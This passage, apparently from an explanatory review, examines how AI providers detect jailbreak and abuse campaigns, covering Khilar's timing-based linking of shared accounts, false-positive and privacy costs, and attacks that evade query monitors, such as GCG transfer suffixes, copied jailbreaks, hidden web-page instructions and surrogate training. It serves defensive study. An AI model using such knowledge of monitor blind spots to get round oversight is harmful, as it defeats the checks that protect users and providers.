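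According to the disclosures that Khilar quotes, classifiers now ban tens of thousands of such accounts, often within two hours of joining a campaign, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Providers also mention behavioural fingerprints and tools for finding coordinated accounts, but do not explain how these work. Jailbreakers who need only a few dozen queries may be harder to catch than these campaigns.

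Khilar's own method uses only the times at which requests arrive and replies finish. If eight programs share 40 accounts, for example, at most eight accounts are busy at once, and they appear to take turns. Khilar tested the method on four kinds of shared pool, including one that picks an account at random for each request. Starting from a fifth of the accounts, it ranked the rest above unrelated accounts within 20 minutes, with an AUC of at least 0.92. It cannot find a campaign in which each program uses only its own account. It also cannot tell a campaign from a legitimate company that spreads its work over ten accounts, because timing can show that accounts share software but is not evidence that their owner is doing anything wrong.

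### Privacy, false accusations and shared accounts

A false positive rate of 0.1% can still mean many false accusations. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its system flags all of the fraudulent accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag about 10,000 honest accounts, which is 29% of all the accounts it flags. For a company whose product runs on the model, a ban would be much more serious than a refused request.

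Shared accounts make this worse. If the library's chatbot runs on a provider's model, all its readers' questions may reach the provider through one account. One reader who spends an evening attempting jailbreaks could then get everyone cut off, and dozens of readers asking how the same novel ends would look like one person rephrasing a refused request. The library could send the provider a separate code for each reader, but that would let the provider follow each reader's questions over time.

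The image detectors store relatively little information. Chen, Carlini and Wagner kept 256 numbers per picture, partly because keeping users' pictures longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Blacklight stores only hashes. The monitors for language models keep the most suspicious prompts in readable form, and those that work across accounts show several customers' conversations to the same reviewing model. Stricter identity checks would make accounts easier to link, but Sun and colleagues note that such checks reduce access and privacy.

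These drawbacks are easiest to justify against attacks that need thousands of queries or accounts, where the evidence is strong and a ban forces the attacker to start again. A handful of reworded prompts is much weaker evidence. It can justify a closer check of the next reply or human review, but seldom a ban.

### Attacks that leave no trail

A GCG suffix optimised on open models may reach the target in a single message, which leaves no series of queries to detect. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that their detector cannot catch such transfer attacks, and combined it with a classifier trained on adversarial examples made on other models. The success rate of one untargeted transfer attack fell from 59.1% to 16.4%, but the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

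Someone who copies a published jailbreak may also need only one query, though a provider may notice when many accounts send the same text. Hidden instructions in a web page arrive through the accounts of the people who read it, so banning those accounts would punish the victims. An attacker who trains a surrogate on a model's replies, as Angell and colleagues did, sends the model many harmless questions. The provider might notice the volume, but it cannot see the rest of the search once the attacker has the replies.
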